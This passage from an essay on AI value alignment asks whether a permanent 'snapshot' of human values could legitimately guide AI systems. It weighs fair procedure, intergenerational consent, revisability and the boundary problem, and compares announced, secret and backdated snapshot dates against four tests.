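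An organiser could answer that a snapshot binds AI systems and leaves people free to form their own values. That freedom may mean little if the same AI systems teach children and answer most of their questions. But Carlsmith points out that developers can't avoid influencing the values of the AI they build, because an AI has no natural values they could leave alone. Lewis's argument is therefore much better at showing why nobody should decide for ever than how to avoid deciding anything.

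### A fair procedure

Many political philosophers think people can be bound by a decision they dislike if the procedure was fair. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, applies this idea to AI. Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values. Even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else, and building it into powerful AI anyway could become a form of domination. So he looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options.

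One possible basis for legitimacy is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are one example, since people defend them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. There is less agreement about AI. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. People who endorse "fairness" may also mean different things by it. Some want AI to treat everyone by the same rules, while others want its benefits shared more equally. If a snapshot recorded only the word, its custodian would have to choose between these meanings.

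Another approach is to ask, as John Rawls did, what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and perhaps also to remain open to human control and to benefit the worst off. If the veil also hid when they would be born, they would be very unlikely to accept a permanent snapshot unless they were confident that people's judgement would get much worse after the cutoff. In the million-year example, each person would have only about one chance in 12,500 of taking part.

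The third approach is to combine people's views, for instance through a vote. Gabriel thinks a vote can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which makes it binding in a way that justifying it by argument alone would not.

Gabriel and Keeling take the procedural view further in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They argue that it isn't enough for an AI to follow its users' intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. They think principles from fair processes can meet that need.

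A snapshot is hard to make legitimate because it affects everyone born later. A fair vote in 2030 gives someone born in 2100 little reason to accept the result if they can never vote on it themselves. Gabriel also wants principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice, but a permanent snapshot fixes the principles before anyone has lived under them. He warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices without noticing them.

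In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask what to do if a whole society is wrong. They mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that certain institutions and social practices make systematic moral error less likely. A vote on a single day would record such an error, which a free press or independent universities might expose over several decades.

Even a fair procedure can demand too much of the people who lose. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, borrows an idea from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people have a stronger interest in not being forced to serve ends they find repugnant than in choosing their own ends. Schliesser directs this at MacAskill's plans for the long-term future, but it applies to snapshots too. A pacifist might accept losing a vote on military spending. If the snapshot then made her own AI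 assistant help with weapons research, she would become part of something she thinks is evil. An organiser could let people exempt their own AI systems, though this would be hard to arrange for decisions that affect everybody.

### A record that people can overrule

Most of these objections weaken if later generations can change the record. AI systems could use it as a reference, pointing out when and how a new policy departs from it, while living people decide what to do. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar for constitutions when Virginia's was 40 years old and two-thirds of the adults alive at its adoption had died. He wanted the constitution to let people revise it every 19 or 20 years, so that each generation could hand it on "with periodical repairs".

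The meaning of a record will change in any case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied. In a substantial share of the cases that people label to train AI, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. An AI that works from a frozen record will constantly have to judge how to apply it, and many of those judgements will show up only in the answers it gives once people are using it. Razeghi shows that an audit of a fixed set of texts can miss failures if a deployed model's answers differ from those texts. Reviewers would therefore have to examine both the record's text and how AI systems were using it.

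The danger is that AI may have damaged the values of the people who revise the record. An organiser could slow revision, for example by requiring 60% support in two votes ten years apart. This would defeat a campaign whose effect faded within weeks, but it wouldn't stop an AI that influenced people steadily for a decade. It would also let 41% of voters protect a record that a faction had captured.

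An organiser could instead use the snapshot only as a veto. AI systems would follow people's present wishes unless the recorded population had clearly opposed them. Even this limited use could do a lot of damage. A veto based on American opinion in 1996 might have stopped AI systems from helping to carry out the legal recognition of same-sex marriage, which most Americans now support.

A veto is easier to defend if it covers only irreversible acts, such as permanently abolishing elections or giving all future children the same values. Blocking these for now leaves later people free to choose. But somebody would still have to decide which acts count as irreversible. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for permission to use a new treatment.

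### Compared with what?

Supporters of a snapshot could accept most of these criticisms and argue that doing nothing would be worse. Gabriel and Ghazavi maintain that technology used on a large scale is never neutral, because it makes some outcomes more likely than others. When Baron Haussmann redesigned Paris, his open boulevards made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. AI systems that talk with a billion people will also influence what later generations want, and those generations won't have consented to that either. If every option binds future people without their consent, the lack of consent can't be a decisive reason to reject only the snapshot.

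Carlsmith describes a dilemma for people who share Yudkowsky's outlook. They expect the future to "crash" if nobody steers it, but steering it risks what Lewis would call tyranny. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the same problem. It argues that a competent worldwide effort to manage the arrival of advanced AI would be preferable. Without one, whoever is in the right place has to prevent a catastrophe, but a small group must not directly decide how the future goes.

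A passer-by may break down a door to put out a fire, but this doesn't entitle them to keep the house. Similarly, if AI really were corrupting people's values, an organiser might be justified in holding some of those values fixed for ten years while researchers learned to detect manipulation. The justification would last only as long as the emergency. To justify a permanent snapshot this way, the organiser would have to show that people would never again be fit to judge for themselves, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

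The comparison also has to include more than two options. Slower AI development, a right to reply and warnings about persuasive chatbots might all protect people's values without freezing them. Nobody knows how bad the corruption would be. Dai's guess at the loss from bad deliberation was more than twice Christiano's, and a faction that wanted an immediate freeze would have a reason to prefer his.

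### Who "the people" are

All these arguments depend on the assumption that some group has the right to decide, or at least to revise what others decided. The political theorist Robert Goodin asked how a democracy can choose that group, a question known as the boundary problem. Voting can't answer it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Jefferson, too, made such a choice without saying so when he counted everyone over 21 in his imaginary society, although Virginia at the time allowed only a minority of its adults to vote.

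*Who Should Decide* (Valentini, 2024) describes three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. One includes everyone the decision affects, another everyone subject to it, and the third people who share a nationality, society or culture.

Including everyone affected is appealing because, as Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. But whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. A snapshot that turned out to cover only chatbots' manners would affect far fewer people than one that also governed genetic engineering. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For a permanent snapshot, this means everyone who will ever live, so the people alive at the cutoff would be a tiny minority.

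Including everyone subject to the decision gives much the same result, because people born later would live under the same AI systems. The third answer would produce a separate snapshot for each nation or culture, and people would then fight over who belonged to each, as they did in New Caledonia.

Arrhenius notes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that proxies could represent future generations. A proxy can safely assume that people in 2200 will want clean air, but will find it much harder to know what they will think about copied minds. Those future people can't dismiss a proxy who gets it wrong.

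Valentini herself thinks democracy is one way of serving values such as equality, self-determination and peace, so no single rule about membership suits every decision. Other theorists would limit what a group may do rather than who belongs to it. They hold that a group may run its own affairs but may not harm outsiders. On this view, the living could record their values and have AI systems follow them for a while, but would have no right to impose harmful rules on people who come later.

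An organiser has to start with some list of people, and any list will leave out some who have a good claim to be on it. That is less unfair if they can join later and reopen the decision, but a permanent snapshot does not allow this.

### Openness helps factions prepare

People can't endorse or challenge a procedure they don't know about. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems in some public settings must meet a standard of public justification. For a snapshot, this would mean telling people the rules, the reasons for them and when their answers will count. But factions would then also know when to campaign, borrow supporters or switch on copied minds.

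Keeping the date of a snapshot secret can protect people from manipulation, but whether that justifies the secrecy depends on whether they have agreed to it. Athletes accept surprise drug tests because they know the rules and know that a test could come on any day. A public lottery among possible dates puts people in the same position, because they know that one of the dates will count but not which one.

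A government that secretly recorded its citizens' opinions, and later announced that these would guide AI forever, would be treating them only as sources of data. They would have had no chance to consider the decision, discuss it or refuse. Even if every answer was accurate, the record would contain no endorsement, which Gabriel thinks is what makes principles binding. Secrecy would also be unfair to honest campaigners. An animal-welfare group that planned to spend two years arguing its case might discover that the government had taken the snapshot in the second month.

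An organiser could reduce this conflict by measuring people's values before asking them to adopt the result. It would collect answers throughout a year, publish the result, and then hold a vote on a date that everyone knew. Factions could campaign to have the record accepted or rejected, but they couldn't change its content. If voters rejected it, the organiser would have to measure again, and a faction could keep forcing new attempts until one suited it. A limit of three attempts, like the one Yudkowsky allowed CEV's designers, would help with this, but a faction that wanted no snapshot would then have to win only three votes.

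Openness about a planned snapshot intensifies the contest most when the result is permanent. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill argues that openly removing the risk of lock-in would also remove the pressure to get there first. If everyone knows they can revise the record, factions have much less reason to prepare for an announced date.

### Locking in the power to change

That assurance is worthless unless someone protects the power to revise the record. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which, as quoted on Overcoming Bias, people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His suggestions include protecting free speech and perhaps setting international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous. These measures would make room for a "long reflection", in which people are safe from disaster and can spend centuries,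 if necessary, working out what a good society would be. In *Better Futures*, he describes a broader goal called "viatopia", where society can guide itself towards a very good future without having to know beforehand what that future looks like.

Jefferson's rule has the same structure. If a generation could repeal the 19-year limit, it could then bind its successors, so the limit protects them only if it is permanent. Even an opponent of perpetual laws needs one, then. More familiarly, the law refuses to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. This refusal takes away one choice to protect all their later ones.

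The paradox gives some support to a very small snapshot. It might contain only the rules people need to change everything else, such as a right for each generation to amend the record and a ban on silencing critics. Such rules settle few questions, so fewer people can complain that someone else's values have been forced on them.

But these rules aren't neutral. A religious community may sincerely believe that free criticism of its faith does great harm. Schliesser complains that MacAskill, though he wants a plurality of values, shows little sensitivity to people who disagree deeply with him, including those who are closed-minded or wary of moral experiments. He also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. A vote could supply some of that consent from the living, but it would not address Hanson's worry that institutions strong enough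 to enforce the rules could impose their own lock-in. Dividing enforcement among rivals would make this less likely, as long as they didn't join forces.

### Testing the three kinds of date

The arguments above suggest four tests for a snapshot:

- **Inclusion:** everyone the record will bind has a say, or has a representative whom they can replace.
- **Publicity:** people know the rules and the reasons for them before they answer, and know that their answers will count.
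- **Resistance to capture:** no faction can control the content except by openly persuading people.
- **Revisability:** people who live under the record can change it by a method that they could realistically use.

The three kinds of date do well on different tests.

| Test | Announced date | Secret date | Backdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Good for the living, who have time to register | Weaker, because people may not know that they are taking part | Worst, because it omits people born since and anyone nobody surveyed |
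| Publicity | Good | Poor, unless people know the rules and the possible dates | Poor, because people didn't know that their answers would count |
| Resistance to capture | Weak against late campaigns and borrowed supporters | Better against outsiders, weak against insiders | Good against new campaigns, weak against whoever picks the year |
| Revisability | Depends on the amendment rules | Depends on the amendment rules | Depends on the amendment rules |

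Every permanent snapshot fails on revisability, no matter when it is taken. It also fails on inclusion, because people born later can neither take part nor replace whoever spoke for them. A better-run vote can't fix this, since the people with the strongest complaint won't have been born when it is held.

A snapshot has a much better chance of being legitimate if it can be revised, and the choice of date then matters more. Announcing the date does best on inclusion and publicity, and the organiser can reduce its main weakness by averaging daily samples over an announced year. Choosing the date by lottery is nearly as open if everyone knows the period and the rules. Keeping the date fully secret sacrifices publicity for protection that may not last, because insiders know the date and may sell that information or use it themselves, as with company record dates.

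Backdating is the hardest to defend as a way of binding people. Someone who answered a Gallup poll in 1996 had no idea that the answer might guide AI systems decades later. But old polls and texts could still be useful if AI systems had no duty to follow them. People could use them to see how opinion had changed since powerful AI arrived, and then look into why. An organiser could publish such a comparison without having the right to bind anyone.
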